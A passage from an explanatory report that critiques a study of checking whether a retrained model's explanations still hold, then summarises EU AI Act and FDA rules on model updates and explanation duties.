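In five pairs, the top ten features were identical and the conservation error was zero. Hemmat and Fatemi present these as cosmetic updates that the method correctly identified, but the two models in each pair should be exactly the same. Three pairs differ only in how the software searches for the nearest examples. A fourth compares two settings that are equal once the inputs are standardised, as they were here. The fifth compares two rules for how many of 13 features to consider at a time, and both give three. These results usefully confirm that the method reports no change when nothing has changed,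 but they don't show that it can identify a small, harmless update.

An update with high coupling can also be unsafe. Hemmat and Fatemi suggest that a developer can go ahead with such an update if accuracy improves, after a short human check. An update that made a classifier rely on grass to recognise cows could meet those conditions if most of the test pictures showed cows on grass. The method can also miss a cue that duplicates another, because it usually replaces one feature at a time. With random forests, the average conservation error was 29.6, compared with a magnitude of 36.2, so the differences in attribution did not explain the changes in score well. Hemmat and Fatemi recommend trying another attribution method in such cases.

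They tested no deep networks or language models. The results of either check depend on the attribution method, as with the image maps discussed earlier. Tools fitted to a model's internal activity, such as sparse autoencoders, also need retesting after an update, and sometimes refitting.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Before selling or using such a system, its provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and transparency. As passed in 2024, the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

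Under Recital 128 (reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, 2024), changes to the algorithm and performance of a system that keeps learning should not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the outset. Article 43(4) makes this exemption binding. A lender's supplier could therefore plan regular retraining without needing a new assessment each time.

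None of these provisions explicitly requires anyone to retest explanations, but they might do so indirectly. Article 13 requires that users of a system be able to interpret its output, so the system might no longer comply if an update made the provider's guidance on interpretation wrong. Article 72 requires providers to monitor compliance after release. However, these duties concern guidance for the lender, not advice already given to applicants.

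Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions already made. Someone refused a loan under a new version of a lender's model can ask for a new explanation, but the article doesn't oblige the lender to honour the explanation it gave for an earlier decision.

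The high-risk duties do not apply yet because a 2026 amendment postponed them (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They are now due to apply in December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar system of advance approval for medical devices that use AI. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. The testing part covers data, retraining, performance and how updates are released, including what to tell users, but it has no separate requirement to retest explanations. If a device displays a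 heat map as one of its outputs, a manufacturer could reasonably include the map in its performance tests.

Both systems would allow a developer to add such tests voluntarily. A lender's supplier could state in its plan that it won't release a retrained model unless a given share of past advice still holds under that model.
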